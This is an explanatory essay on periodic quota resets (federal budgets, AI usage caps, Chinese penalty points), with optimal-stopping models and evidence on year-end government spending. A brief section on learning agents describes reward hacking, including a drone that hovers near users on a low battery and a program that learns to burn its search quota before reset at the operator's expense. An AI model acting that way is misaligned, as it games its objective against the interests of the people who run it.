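# Periodic quota resets: why agents use up or save an expiring allowance, and how reset rules change their behaviour

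## What a renewing allowance is

A renewing allowance limits how much of something an agent may use in a set period, and it returns to its full amount when the period ends. The agent can be a person, an office, a company or a computer program. Examples include annual budgets, weekly caps on AI model use, and the penalty points that drivers collect for traffic offences. In all of them, the value of a unit to the agent changes with the date, so the agent's behaviour changes even when its needs stay the same.

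Government money is the clearest example. Congress funds much of the US government with appropriations that cover one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. An agency has to obligate the money within that year, which means committing to pay it, for example by signing a contract or hiring someone. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), the reference manual of GAO, Congress's audit office, describes any money not obligated by the end of 30 September as "expired". New purchases then have to come out of the next year's appropriation, but the agency has five more fiscal years to pay the bills for its earlier commitments. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiration and Cancellation of Unobligated Funds* (2024), the account closes and the agency permanently loses any remaining balance.

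Suppose an office in such an agency has $1.2 million for the year. In February it turns down a useful $100,000 training programme because its boiler is old and a new one would cost about that much. The boiler lasts, so in the last week of September the office spends the $100,000 on furniture that few people wanted, rather than lose the money. Each decision is understandable, but together they mean that public money has paid for furniture instead of training. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) looked for this pattern in federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* and found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. An earlier version of the paper described the mechanism as a "rainy day fund" that an organisation builds up early in the year and then has to spend in a rush if it turns out not to be needed.

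A weekly cap on AI use has the same parts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives most of its paying users one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. The weekly reset comes at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to the account, and the user then gets the full weekly allowance, regardless of how much they used the week before.

Penalty points on a driving licence also work as a renewing allowance, although the driver collects them instead of spending them. The Chinese Ministry of Public Security's *道路交通安全违法行为记分管理办法* (2021), roughly "measures for scoring road traffic violations", sets a national limit of 12 points in a twelve-month cycle. Using a hand-held phone at the wheel adds 3 points, running a red light adds 6, and driving after drinking adds 12. At 12 points, the police take the licence away until the driver has finished a course and passed an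 exam. A driver who ends the cycle with 11 or fewer, and has paid the fines, goes back to zero. The driver in effect has 11 points of room each cycle. Any unused room lapses at the end, as the agency's money does, and doesn't raise the next cycle's limit.

### The terms

An *allowance*, or *quota*, is a limit on how much of something an agent may use, or how much risk it may take, in a stated time. The *quota-setter* is whoever grants the allowance and bears the expense or harm of its use. Congress and Anthropic do both, while the Chinese ministry grants the allowance on behalf of other road users, who bear the harm. A *reset* is the moment a used allowance returns to its full amount, and *expiry* is the loss of unused allowance at a reset. Resets usually come with expiry, but a quota-setter can prevent expiry by letting agents keep what they did not use.

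Sales managers use the word "quota" for the amount a salesperson must sell in a quarter to earn a bonus. That is a *target*, a minimum that an agent is rewarded for reaching within a set period. People probably confuse targets with allowances because both have deadlines and both produce odd behaviour near them. The pressures differ, though, because an agent with unused allowance is about to lose something it already has, while an agent short of a target is running out of time to earn a reward.

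*Burning* means spending allowance on things of little value, either because it is about to expire or because leaving it unspent would later count against the agent. The office's furniture purchase is an example of the first kind. If the manager had bought the furniture for fear that Congress would see $100,000 left over and cut next year's grant, it would be the second kind, and that motive would remain even if unspent money never expired. *Hoarding* means holding allowance back from worthwhile uses, whether to insure against a later need or beyond any plausible need. The term is neutral here, so keeping $100,000 for a boiler that might really fail is sensible insurance but still counts as hoarding, because the training programme went unfunded.

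### The choices that make up a reset rule

Two allowances of the same size can lead to quite different behaviour, depending on how they renew. A quota-setter has six choices to make.

1. The length of the period. Anthropic uses five hours and a week, the Chinese ministry a year, and Congress typically gives military construction five years. Congress can also go below a year. As GAO recounts, it once funded emergency grants for heating fuel only until 30 June 1980, because it did not want the money to go on air conditioners. A severe heat wave followed that summer, and Congress extended the money to the full fiscal year and let it pay for fans.

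2. What happens to unused units. They can expire, as annual appropriations do. A rule that lets the agent use them in a later period is *carryover*, and it may be full, capped or limited in time. At the far end are "no-year" appropriations, which stay available until the agency has spent them. The Chinese rules also carry something forward, but it is a debt: points for an offence whose fine is overdue move into the next cycle.

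3. Whether the agent can borrow from the next period. US agencies generally can't, since the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells some of its users a form of borrowing. In OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* the company explains that a purchased reset "pulls your normal weekly allowance forward". The user gets a full allowance at once, the next automatic reset moves to seven days after the user's first request from then on, and the old reset date falls away.

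4. Whether the boundary is fixed or moves. In a *fixed window* the count returns to zero at set dates. These need not be the same dates for everyone: all federal agencies share 30 September, while each Chinese driver's cycle runs from the day of that driver's first licence. Anthropic's five-hour period starts only when the user sends a first message, so the user has some say over where the boundary falls. A *rolling window* has no boundary to wait for, because the limit applies to every stretch of a given length, wherever it starts. Hong Kong's rule is of this kind if one reads it literally. According to CLIC's *How it works*, a page on a Hong Kong legal-information site, a driver who incurs 15 or more points "within a period of 2 years" is liable to disqualification.

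5. Whether the agent knows the date. An agency knows it years ahead, and Claude users can look up their next reset in the settings. OpenAI, on the other hand, sometimes restores allowances without a fixed schedule as a promotion, as it describes in OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. A user can hope for one of these resets but can't plan around it.

6. Whether past use affects the next grant. Anthropic's weekly allowance comes back in full regardless. Congress decides on each appropriation afresh and is free to take account of what the agency did with the last one. The Chinese scheme clears the points but keeps part of the record. Drivers can ordinarily work off up to 6 points in a cycle by taking safety classes or doing volunteer work, and the ministry closes that route to anyone it has punished for drink-driving or for fleeing an accident in the last three cycles.

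The choices interact. For instance, carryover gives agents less reason to use up their allowance before it resets, but that reason returns if the quota-setter cuts the next grant in response to the unspent balance.

### Why quota-setters use periods at all

A quota-setter could avoid the problems of expiry by granting a lump sum that the agent can use at any time. No-year appropriations come close to this. GAO calls their advantages to the spending agency "obvious" but recommends against them unless there are compelling reasons, because Congress loses control over how much a programme spends from year to year. A time limit forces the agency to return to Congress, which can then review what the programme achieved and reconsider its funding. That is much harder to do once the agency holds a balance that never lapses.

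Reset periods also spread load. A server that can handle a thousand users over a week may not be able to handle them all on Monday morning, and a weekly limit doesn't prevent that. A service can therefore apply a shorter limit alongside the weekly one. Anthropic tells users of its government service that the five-hour window limits use "in a short burst" and the seven-day window limits use across the week. It cites capacity and fair access as its reasons for adjusting limits.

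The ceiling on an allowance also limits exposure, meaning how much can go wrong before somebody steps in. In China, a driver with an ordinary licence who reaches 12 points must take a seven-day course. Under Beijing Municipal Government's *Retraining Session and Exam for Vehicle Drivers Accumulating 12 Points*, the course grows by seven days with each further 12 points in the same cycle, up to 60 days. Resetting the count keeps the limit tied to how the person drives now. Under a lifetime limit, a driver who picked up 11 points at the age of twenty would still, at sixty, be one unfastened seat belt (1 point) away from losing the licence.

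### Resources and risks

The agency's money and the user's computing time are *resource allowances*. Each unit uses up something the quota-setter provides, but the agent is meant to do something worthwhile with it, and Congress would have reason to worry if an agency spent none of its money. Penalty points are a *risk allowance*, which counts harm, exposure or rule-breaking instead of money or materials. Each use is a harm or a chance of one. The Chinese ministry's stated aim is fewer violations and accidents, so it would like drivers to use no points at all. The police intervene at the ceiling, but the 11 points below it are not a ration for drivers to use.

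How much burning matters depends on what the allowance permits. An office that burns its budget wastes money on bad furniture, but a driver who takes more chances in the last week of a cycle, because the points will soon expire, puts other people in danger. The difference is even greater for hoarding, since a driver who saves points by obeying the law is doing exactly what the ministry wants. So a remedy for one kind of allowance can be a mistake for the other. Letting an agency keep its unspent money may stop a September rush, but letting a careful driver carry 11 unused points into the next year would permit a lot of bad driving.

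Drivers have less reason to use up an expiring risk allowance than the points alone would suggest, because points are rarely the only penalty. In China, they come on top of the ordinary penalty. Someone with 11 points of room on the last day of the cycle still pays the fine for running a red light, and may still crash. Spare room evidently has some value to drivers even so, since the ministry found it necessary to punish people who take another driver's points for money, and the punishment includes 12 points of their own.

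### Agents that learn

An agent doesn't have to read the rules or think about deadlines for any of this to happen. A learning agent is a program that tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designer chooses the reward but not the policy, so the agent can learn behaviour the designer didn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for coverage and so hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low. This is usually called reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it.

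Such a program can also learn to respond to a reset date. For example, it might be allowed a hundred database searches a day and earn reward for every useful record it finds, with no penalty for searching. On some days during training, it will happen to have searches left shortly before the midnight reset and use them on long shots. A few of these find useful records and none reduces its reward, so training strengthens the habit, provided the program can observe the time or something that tracks it. Although nobody instructed the program to use up its quota, this is still burning, at least if the searches cost the operator more than the occasional record is worth.

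### Telling burning from lateness and from season

On its own, a jump in spending just before a reset is weak evidence of burning, because some needs peak then. GAO notes that some programmes have predictable fourth-quarter surges for cyclical or seasonal reasons, and it does not treat an order placed on the last day of the year as improper in itself. Under federal law, an agency may use a year's money only for a genuine need of that year. GAO's example of a violation is an agency buying a truckload of pencils at the end of the year when it already has enough for several years.

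Procrastination is harder to distinguish from spending to use up an allowance, because a deadline prompts both. In a 1921 case that GAO reports, an agency ordered gasoline three days before the fiscal year ended in June, for delivery in monthly instalments over the following year. The Comptroller General, who headed GAO, disallowed the order, but remarked that an agency might well need a typewriter during the year and not buy it until late June. The late typewriter is procrastination, since the agency would have been right to buy it in March. The gasoline falls between procrastination and waste, because the agency had a use for it but ordered it in June to use up expiring money.

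One can identify seasonal demand by moving the reset date, or imagining it moved. Demand for heating fuel stays in the winter wherever the fiscal year ends, while burning and procrastination both follow the deadline. To tell those two apart, one has to look at what the agent bought. A procrastinator's late purchases are as good as early ones, whereas an agent that is burning accepts things it would have refused six months before. Liebman and Mahoney also found that federal information-technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings, which fits burning better than procrastination.

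Hoarding and procrastination are similarly easy to confuse early in the period, because both leave money in the account in spring. A promise of emergency funds would distinguish them. An office that had been saving in case its boiler failed would go ahead with its training programme, while one that had been procrastinating would still delay it.

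## How the value of a unit falls as the reset approaches

The office that turned down a training programme in February and bought furniture in September lowered its standards over the year. Even an office with a sensible plan would do this, because it has fewer chances left to find a better use for the money as the year goes on. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly how far and how fast the standard should fall.

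### One unit, four days

Suppose an agent receives one unit of allowance every four days, and an unused unit expires at the reset. Each day brings one opportunity, and taking it uses one unit. The opportunity's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and doesn't depend on earlier values. The agent sees the value before deciding whether to take the opportunity, and can't go back to one it has refused.

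The value of a unit is easiest to calculate backwards from the last day. Let V(k) be the agent's expected reward from an unspent unit when k opportunities are still to come. After the last day the unit is worthless, so V(0) = 0. On the last day the agent should therefore take any opportunity, which is worth 0.5 on average, so V(1) = 0.5. On the third day the agent can expect 0.5 from waiting, so it should take the day's opportunity only if that is worth more than 0.5. Half of all opportunities are, and they average 0.75. In the other half of cases the agent waits and expects 0.5, so V(2) = (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625.

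The same reasoning works for any day. If waiting is worth c, the agent takes the day's opportunity with probability 1 − c and gets (1 + c)/2 on average. With probability c it waits, and expects c. Adding the two cases gives (1 + c²)/2, so

V(k) = (1 + V(k−1)²) / 2.

The agent's *reservation value* is the least an opportunity must be worth for the agent to spend a unit on it now. Here it equals V(k−1), the reward the agent expects if it keeps the unit for the remaining days.

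| Day | Reservation value | Chance that the agent uses the unit that day | Average value of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 26% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 22% | 0.50 |

The whole period is worth V(4) = 0.742 to the agent, or 0.185 a day. An agent that always took the first opportunity would average 0.5, and one that could see all four in advance would average 0.8. An agent that kept the same standard throughout, instead of lowering it as the reset approached, would do best with a standard of about 0.53. It would still average only 0.705, because in 8% of periods no opportunity would meet the standard and the unit would expire.

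If an opportunity worth 0.6 turns up every day for five days, the agent refuses it on days 1 and 2, would take it on day 3 or 4, and would refuse it again on day 5, after the reset. The agent's choice here depends only on how many chances it has left to find something better.

Suppose each use now costs the quota-setter 0.4, where before it cost nothing. The agent ignores this cost, so on day 4 it will use the unit even on something worth 0.1. The quota-setter would prefer standards of 0.72, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.40 on the four days. On day 1 this is only slightly stricter than the agent's own standard, but on day 4 the gap is 0.40. Nearly all of the conflict therefore comes at the end of the period, not from the agent's early refusals. In about 9% of periods, the agent uses the unit on day 4 for something worth less than it costs.

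An agent with several units has to track both the time left and the number of units left. Its reservation value is the amount one unit adds to what it can expect from the remaining days. With two units on day 1, the agent in the example should accept anything above 0.50. If it still has both, its reservation value drops to 0.38 on day 2 and to zero on day 3, when it has as many units as opportunities. If it uses one on day 1, its reservation value for the other rises to 0.63 on day 2. Because the reservation value falls as time passes and rises as units are used, a user who has run through most of a weekly allowance by Tuesday becomes more selective, while one who has barely touched it by Saturday becomes less so.

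Mathematicians call the one-unit version Moser's problem. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) is about an agent that seeks the smallest number instead of the largest, but the two versions are equivalent if every value is subtracted from 1. When many opportunities remain, the unit is worth about 1 − 2/n, where n is the number still to come, so most of the fall comes late. The reservation value is about 0.98 with a hundred days to go after today and still 0.86 with ten to go, then drops to zero over those last ten days.

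The amount of use falls as the reset approaches. In a long period, Gnedin reports, the agent uses its unit on average a third of the way through. The chance that it still holds the unit after a fraction t of the period is close to (1 − t)², or about a quarter at the halfway point and 1% after nine-tenths of the period. The table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with use most likely on day 1. An expiring unit is therefore enough to make late uses worse than early ones, but a September rush requires an allowance that the agent can divide.

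### A budget to divide between two half-years

Liebman and Mahoney model an agency with a budget B for one year, split into two six-month periods. Spending x in a period is worth a·v(x) to the agency, where a represents how much the agency needs to spend in that period. The value of a is random, with the same distribution in both periods, and the agency learns it only when the period begins. The function v is increasing and concave, so each extra dollar adds value, but less than the dollar before. Money left at the end of the year is worth nothing to the agency.

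An agency's needs can change because of an influenza outbreak, a shift in military strategy or a change in prices. Liebman and Mahoney mention construction projects that came in below their projected cost during a recession. Returns diminish partly because agencies fund their most valuable projects first, and partly because an agency has a fixed number of contracting specialists, who can give less time to each contract in a busy month. The set-up resembles the standard economic account of why households save, except that the agency knows its future income and is unsure of its needs.

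In the first half, the agency spends until its last dollar is worth as much as it expects the last dollar of the second half to be worth. In the second half, it spends whatever remains because there is no later period to save for. Liebman and Mahoney show that, as a result, expected spending is higher in the second half and its average quality, meaning value per dollar spent, is lower.

Suppose v(x) = √x, a is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the budget is 10. The average need is 2. The last unit spent is worth a/(2√x), and the agency equalises this value in the first half with its expected value in the second, so the ratio of first-half to second-half spending is (a/2)². If the first-half need is low (a = 1), the ratio is 1 to 4, and the agency spends 2 and keeps 8. If it is high (a = 3), the ratio is 9 to 4, and the agency spends 6.92 and keeps 3.08. Expected spending is 4.46 in the first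 half and 5.54 in the second.

An even split would be 5 and 5. After a low draw, the agency moves 3 units from the first half to the second, but after a high draw it moves only 1.92 the other way. It compares the need it sees with the average need it expects later. A low draw is half that average and a high draw is only one and a half times it, so the low draw has more effect. With the square root, the first-half share is at most one half on average, whatever the distribution of needs. If a is the need in the first half and m is the average need, the first-half share is a²/(a² + m²), which is never more than a/(2m), and a/(2m) averages exactly one half.

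In the 2013 version of their paper, Liebman and Mahoney state the spending result slightly too generally, for every increasing and concave v. Their proof requires first-half spending to be a concave function of a, which doesn't follow from the concavity of v. Suppose v(x) is x to the power 2/3, and a is 1.1 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The agency then spends an average of 5.14 of its 10 units in the first half, because it usually sees a need slightly above the average of 1 and responds strongly. Value per unit still falls in the second half, by about 5%. For power-law returns, the result holds whenever they diminish at least as fast as the square root. The returns that Liebman and Mahoney fit to federal data diminish much faster, so the error doesn't undermine their application.

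In the square-root case, value per unit spent is 1.04 in the first half and 0.83 in the second. Some of the drop is due to diminishing returns, since the agency spends more in the second half. The rest occurs because second-half spending matches need less closely. In the first half the agency spends heavily when need is high and lightly when it is low, but second-half spending depends on what was left over. An agency with 8 units left will spend all 8 whether need in the second half is high or low.

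### When late spending counts as waste

Spending can be worse than average and still be worth its cost, so lower quality doesn't necessarily mean waste. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when its marginal value to the agency is below the social cost of funds, which is what a dollar of budget costs society, including whatever else the dollar could have bought. In their model, Congress values the agency's work as much as the agency does but also counts this cost. It sets the budget at the level where an extra dollar would, on average, be worth what it costs.

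In the square-root case with a budget of 10, one more unit would add 0.46 to expected value, so a funder would choose this budget if the cost of funds were 0.46. The four equally likely years then look like this.

| First draw | Second draw | Spent in first half | Spent in second half | Value of the last unit spent in second half | Second-half units worth less than 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
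| Low | Low | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.18 | 6.8 |
| Low | High | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| High | Low | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| High | High | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.86 | 0 |

In a year with two low draws, the agency spends 8 units in the second half, but only about the first 1.2 are worth their cost. The remaining 6.8 or so add about 1.7 in value and cost 3.1. Averaged over the four kinds of year, the agency wastes 2.2 units in the second half, or 22% of its budget.

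The funder in this example has made no mistake. A smaller budget would reduce waste in low years, but it would also leave less money in years with two high draws, when an extra unit in the second half would be worth 0.86. If the funder must set the budget before anyone knows the need, and the agency loses what it doesn't spend, a budget large enough for high-need years will lead to some waste in low-need years. So wasteful year-end spending doesn't by itself show that an agency's budget is too large.

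Some of the waste comes well before the end. After a low first draw, the agency spends 2 units in the first half, and about 0.8 of that goes on purchases worth less than they cost. The agency can see by then that it will probably have money to spare, so it lowers its standards early. A real office that has had a quiet winter would probably do the same, so counting bad purchases in September alone will miss some of the effect.

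### Taking the assumptions away

The model relies on expiry, diminishing returns, patience and uncertainty. Removing them one at a time eliminates the waste in only some cases.

The effect of expiry is the easiest to isolate. Suppose the agency received a credit of 0.46, the cost of a unit, for each unit it returned. After two low draws it would spend about 1.1 units in the first half and 1.2 in the second, and return the other 7.7. Expected spending would be 3.6 units in the first half and 3.8 in the second, so the late surge would almost vanish. But the agency would save more early on, spending 1.1 units instead of 2 after a low first draw. In the four-day example, the agent would adopt exactly the standards the quota-setter wanted if a leftover unit were worth 0.4 to it. In these examples, expiry makes the agent hoard slightly less than it otherwise would, though people sometimes blame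 it for hoarding as well as burning. Liebman and Mahoney also extend their model to carryover, which helps if Congress doesn't take back the saved money.

Without diminishing returns, the agency has no reason to spread its spending. If v(x) = x, it spends all 10 units in the first half after a high draw and none after a low one. Expected spending is 5 in each half, so the surge disappears. But value per unit still falls from 3 to 2, and after two low draws the agency spends its whole budget on uses worth 1 each. This is close to the four-day example, where the agent can't divide its single unit. The fall in value per unit is therefore a more robust prediction than the late surge, and an allowance can encourage a lot of burning without a late jump in use that an auditor would notice.

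An impatient agent saves less. If the agency gives second-half value a weight of 0.8, it spends an average of 5.3 units in the first half and 4.7 in the second, which reverses the pattern. It still has 7.2 units left to use up after a low first draw, so the worst years change little. In the four-day example, an agent with no concern for the future takes the first opportunity and earns 0.5. It never has a unit left to burn on the last day, but it earns a third less than a patient agent would.

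Without uncertainty, an agent has no reason to save as a precaution. An agency whose need is always 2 spends 5 units in each half at the same quality, and any waste comes from a budget that was too large from the start. An agent that knows all four daily values in advance picks the best day, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Predictable seasonal changes don't count as uncertainty. Liebman and Mahoney note that these changes would shift spending and quality over the year, and that the model's predictions hold once one subtracts those shifts.

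The size of a spending surge alone doesn't show how uncertain needs are. Liebman and Mahoney point out that a large surge could come from very uncertain needs with mildly diminishing returns, or from less uncertain needs with steeply diminishing returns. They use the late drop in quality as a second measurement to separate the two. In the monthly version of the 2013 paper's model that fits both federal figures, needs vary so widely that the same spending is worth more than five times as much in a month one standard deviation above the median as in the median month.

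This is one reason the economist Stuart Baumann doubts that uncertainty and expiry fully explain the late surge. In *Putting It Off for Later* (2019), Baumann uses British data to argue for procrastination instead. In a plain-language summary of the same title, Baumann observes that any explanation needs one force that makes departments hold money back and another that makes them spend it before the year ends. Uncertainty and expiry could be those forces, but only if demand for a department's services were many times less predictable than inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The comparison is a little unfair, since national averages are smoother than a single department's needs. Even so, a fivefold swing from one month to another seems like a lot for an organisation that mostly does the same things every year.

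In Baumann's alternative explanation, which doesn't require uncertainty, officials put off spending because it takes effort, then rush because their managers judge them partly on whether they used the budget. The impatience for benefits discussed above makes an agent spend early, but impatience about effort makes it spend late, because the work of arranging a contract comes now and most of the benefit comes later. Liebman and Mahoney assume that agencies have no such self-control problems, but acknowledge that if they do, a deadline may help move stalled projects forward.

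Procrastination also makes the poor quality of year-end projects harder to interpret. A contracting office with a fixed staff will probably do worse work in a crowded September whatever caused the crowding, so low ratings don't rule procrastination out. A better test is to let departments keep their unspent money. The rush should fade if they were saving against uncertain needs, because they could keep the reserve, but it should continue if they were putting off the work and their managers still expected them to use the budget by the end of the year.

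## Year-end spending in governments

In 1980 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on the rush to commit expiring federal money. According to GAO's *Year-End Spending* (1998), the subcommittee found that the rush often led to weak competition between suppliers, vague descriptions of the work, badly negotiated contracts and low-priority purchases. GAO's own figures for 1977 and 1978 showed that a disproportionate share of commitments fell late in the year, especially at certain agencies. GAO warned in *Control of Yearend Spending* (1980) that abuses occur where nobody effectively monitors how agencies carry out their budgets.

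By 1998 GAO was fairly optimistic. Government Executive's *Year-end buying binge slows* (1998) quotes its conclusion that there were now more safeguards and, in most programmes, "fewer resources available for low-priority purchases". This makes sense, because an agency with a tight budget has better uses for its last dollar. However, Liebman and Mahoney point out that GAO couldn't examine quarterly spending for 1997 because agencies hadn't reported it fully. It was therefore unclear whether the problem had gone away.

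### How much agencies spend late

Liebman and Mahoney had much better data: a record of nearly every federal contract from fiscal 2004 to 2009, covering 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion. They looked at contracts because most other federal spending can't surge in September. Annual deadlines don't apply to interest or mandatory programmes, and an agency that uses leftover money to hire someone will have to keep paying that person next year.

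Agencies committed 8.7% of their contract money in the last week of the fiscal year, when an even weekly share would be 1.9%. September as a whole accounted for 16.5%. The last week had 5.6% of the contracts by number, so the average contract signed then was about one and a half times the usual size. Every major agency exceeded an even share that week, committing at least 3.6% of its contract money.

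The pattern has persisted. Fichtner and Michel's *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* (2016) found that 16.3% of contract spending over fiscal 2003 to 2015 occurred in September. In fiscal 2025, agencies other than the Pentagon committed $103.6 billion of their $277.2 billion in contract spending, or 37%, in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025). That share partly reflects a slump in the third quarter, when the government was cancelling contracts, and would have been about 35% without it.

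The mix of late purchases also suggests that the deadline matters. Liebman and Mahoney found the largest surges in construction, furniture, office equipment and information technology, where agencies usually have some continuing need and can choose when to meet it. Spending on fuel and weapons systems hardly surged. Agencies can't use this year's money to stock up on next year's fuel, and weapons systems have long planning horizons and often come with money that lasts more than a year.

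Liebman and Mahoney based one of their tests on an anecdote. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that at 9 p.m. every 30 September, someone would call from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended, to ask whether the western office could use some money in its remaining three hours. In the contract data, they found that spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts below $100,000, the level at which heavier oversight begins, was 75% higher on the last day. They found no such effect for larger contracts or for the rest of the last week, so a seasonal need could hardly explain the increase.

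Congress causes some of the delay in spending. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that agencies hold back early in the year because they can't be sure how much money they will get. Between 2000 and 2009, Congress never finished the annual appropriations on time. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay in appropriations, about the average, adds one percentage point to September's share of contract spending, from a base of about 15%. If spending were spread evenly over the year, September's share would be about 8%, so late appropriations explain only a small part of the surge.

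### Whether the late projects are worse

Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using ratings from a government website that tracks major IT projects. Their sample had 686 projects with planned spending of $130 billion, and 14% of the projects had their first contract signed in the last week of a fiscal year. They left out two very large projects, worth $65 billion together. Both had above-average ratings and had started earlier in the year, so including them would probably have strengthened the result.

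Each project had a rating from 0 to 10, based on its cost, its schedule and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer. The rating was the average of the three or the officer's evaluation, whichever was lower. Of the money in last-week projects, 48.7% was in projects rated below 4, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. Liebman and Mahoney also controlled for year, agency and project type. Across these comparisons, last-week projects had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average they scored about one point lower.

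The 2017 version in the *American Economic Review* differs in some of these numbers. Liebman and Mahoney's abstract keeps the figure of 4.9 times for last-week spending but drops the range of 2.2 to 5.6 for quality. *Use it or lose it* (2017), from the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, gives more detail. The odds of a lower score are at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects, and 25.79% of them score one or two, against 3.04% of other projects. These shares are much lower than the 2013 ones, but the ratio between them is higher. The two sets of shares probably aren't comparable, since scores of one and two fit the officers' five-point scale better than the overall rating.

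The size of the gap depends heavily on a few expensive projects. If every project counts equally instead of by its cost, 10.6% of last-week projects in 2013 had poor ratings, compared with 5.7% in the rest of the year. The sample has about 96 last-week projects, so roughly ten of them had poor ratings. Liebman and Mahoney still find a statistically significant gap with equal weighting, but it is smaller. So there is fairly good evidence that late projects are worse, but not that they are five times worse.

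The lower ratings for year-end projects came entirely from the officers' evaluations, since these projects did not do significantly worse on cost or schedule. Liebman and Mahoney think this is unsurprising, because an agency that misses a milestone can reset it and then appear to be on time, while the officers can take the missed milestone into account. Still, the main evidence of waste in federal contracts depends on the judgement of a few dozen officials.

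### Other explanations for the low ratings

An officer might give a project a lower rating simply because it began in the September rush. If so, the ratings gap between these projects and others should be wider among officers who had been at the agency long enough to remember the rush. Liebman and Mahoney compared 357 projects under officers with more than three years at their agency with 235 under newer officers and found a similar gap in both groups, which suggests that memory of the rush doesn't drive the ratings. This is a fairly weak test, though, because newer officers can look up a contract's date just as easily and may share their colleagues' low opinion of September projects.

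Late projects may also have low ratings because bad contracting offices tend to be slow, in which case those offices would do equally bad work under any deadline. Liebman and Mahoney tested this with fixed effects for each contracting office, which compare projects from the same office at different times of year. They could identify the office for 275 of the 671 projects in this part of the analysis. The gap was still about one point. It was statistically significant when projects were weighted equally, but imprecise when they were weighted by cost.

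This is decent evidence that the effect doesn't come only from a few slow and incompetent offices. It doesn't rule out that every office procrastinates, since a September rush would still make each office's late projects worse than its early ones.

The sample is also weak because it includes only projects that were still active in early 2010. It covers 85% of the spending on major projects begun in 2007 or later, but only 28% of the spending on older ones. Liebman and Mahoney argue that agencies will have cancelled the worst year-end projects and finished the best of those begun earlier in the year, so the true gap is probably larger. A statistical correction gave a larger gap, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from the original. I don't think the direction of the bias is obvious, because bad projects can also drag on for years while good ones end and drop out of the sample.

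The gap doesn't shrink when Liebman and Mahoney control for the type of project, so it can't be due to agencies leaving poorer types of project until the end of the year.

The remaining explanations are that agencies approve less valuable projects when money is about to expire, and that they manage projects badly when they have too many to sign at once. There is some direct evidence of haste. In the full contract data, about 20% of spending goes to contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid, and this share rises by 1.7 percentage points in the last week. Liebman and Mahoney say they can't tell how much of the fall in quality comes from haste and how much from less valuable projects.

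### Evidence from other countries

*December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer, 2020) separates the effect of the deadline from that of the season by comparing countries whose fiscal years end at different times. It uses daily payments by 27 OECD countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013. Each country's payments rose at the end of its own fiscal year. If donors were responding to Christmas or to the World Bank's own calendar, their payments would have bunched around similar dates. Eichenauer concludes that the fiscal year causes the spike.

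These payments are unusual, however. An earlier draft of the study, *December fever in public finance* (Eichenauer, 2016), explains that many go into trust funds, which work like savings accounts. The donor's finance ministry counts the money as spent, but it doesn't expire once it is in the fund, so it can be held until there is a good project. A late payment may therefore be no worse than an early one. The study is strong evidence about timing, but it can't show that late spending is wasteful.

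In *Year-End Purchases in Finnish Municipalities*, Keloharju (2017) studied almost ten million bills from 19 municipalities, worth €28.7 billion. December accounted for 13.0% of the total, and 31 December alone for 3.9%. In three cities, Keloharju could match the bills to budgets. Among budget lines of at least €10 million, each extra percentage point left unspent at the start of December went with an extra 0.34 points of spending that month. The link was much weaker for smaller budgets. It doesn't prove that leftover money caused the spending, because the same pattern would appear if officials had planned a large purchase for December.

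The central administrations, which are supposed to monitor the other departments, had the lowest share of total spending in December, at 11.2%. But they recorded 32.5% of their spending on materials and consumables in that month.

Ukraine has the best data on prices, because its public bodies must report their purchases on a single electronic platform. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, analysed 10.79 million purchases from 2017 to 2021. In December, public bodies made 79% more purchases than in an average month and spent 34% more. December purchases attracted 1.4 bidders on average, compared with 2.2 in January. Only 8.4% were large enough to require a competitive auction, compared with 16% to 20% in other months.

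Klymak and Baumann first compared the winning price with the buyer's own estimate. With controls for the buyer, supplier, industry and year, prices were about 0.4 percentage points higher in December. Most of this came from fewer bidders, since the difference fell to about 0.13 points among purchases with the same number of bidders and similarly busy suppliers. But a buyer who expects high prices in December may raise the estimate, which would hide part of the increase.

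To avoid this problem, they estimated each supplier's costs from its bids. A higher bid brings more profit if it wins but is less likely to win. If p(b) is the chance of winning with a bid of b, and c is the supplier's cost, the most profitable bid satisfies

b − c = −p(b) / p′(b),

where p′(b) is the rate at which the chance of winning changes as the bid rises. Klymak and Baumann trained a neural network to estimate p(b), then used the formula to calculate c from the actual bids. They found that suppliers' margins were about 7.5% higher at the end of the year in auctions with little competition. This relies on suppliers bidding optimally, and the method can't estimate the costs of whoever bids last, so the figure is less certain than the 0.4 points.

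Overpaying is a different kind of loss from funding a bad project. If a ministry pays too much for a useful machine, the public still gets the machine and the supplier gets the extra money. But the effect on the ministry's budget is much the same as waste.

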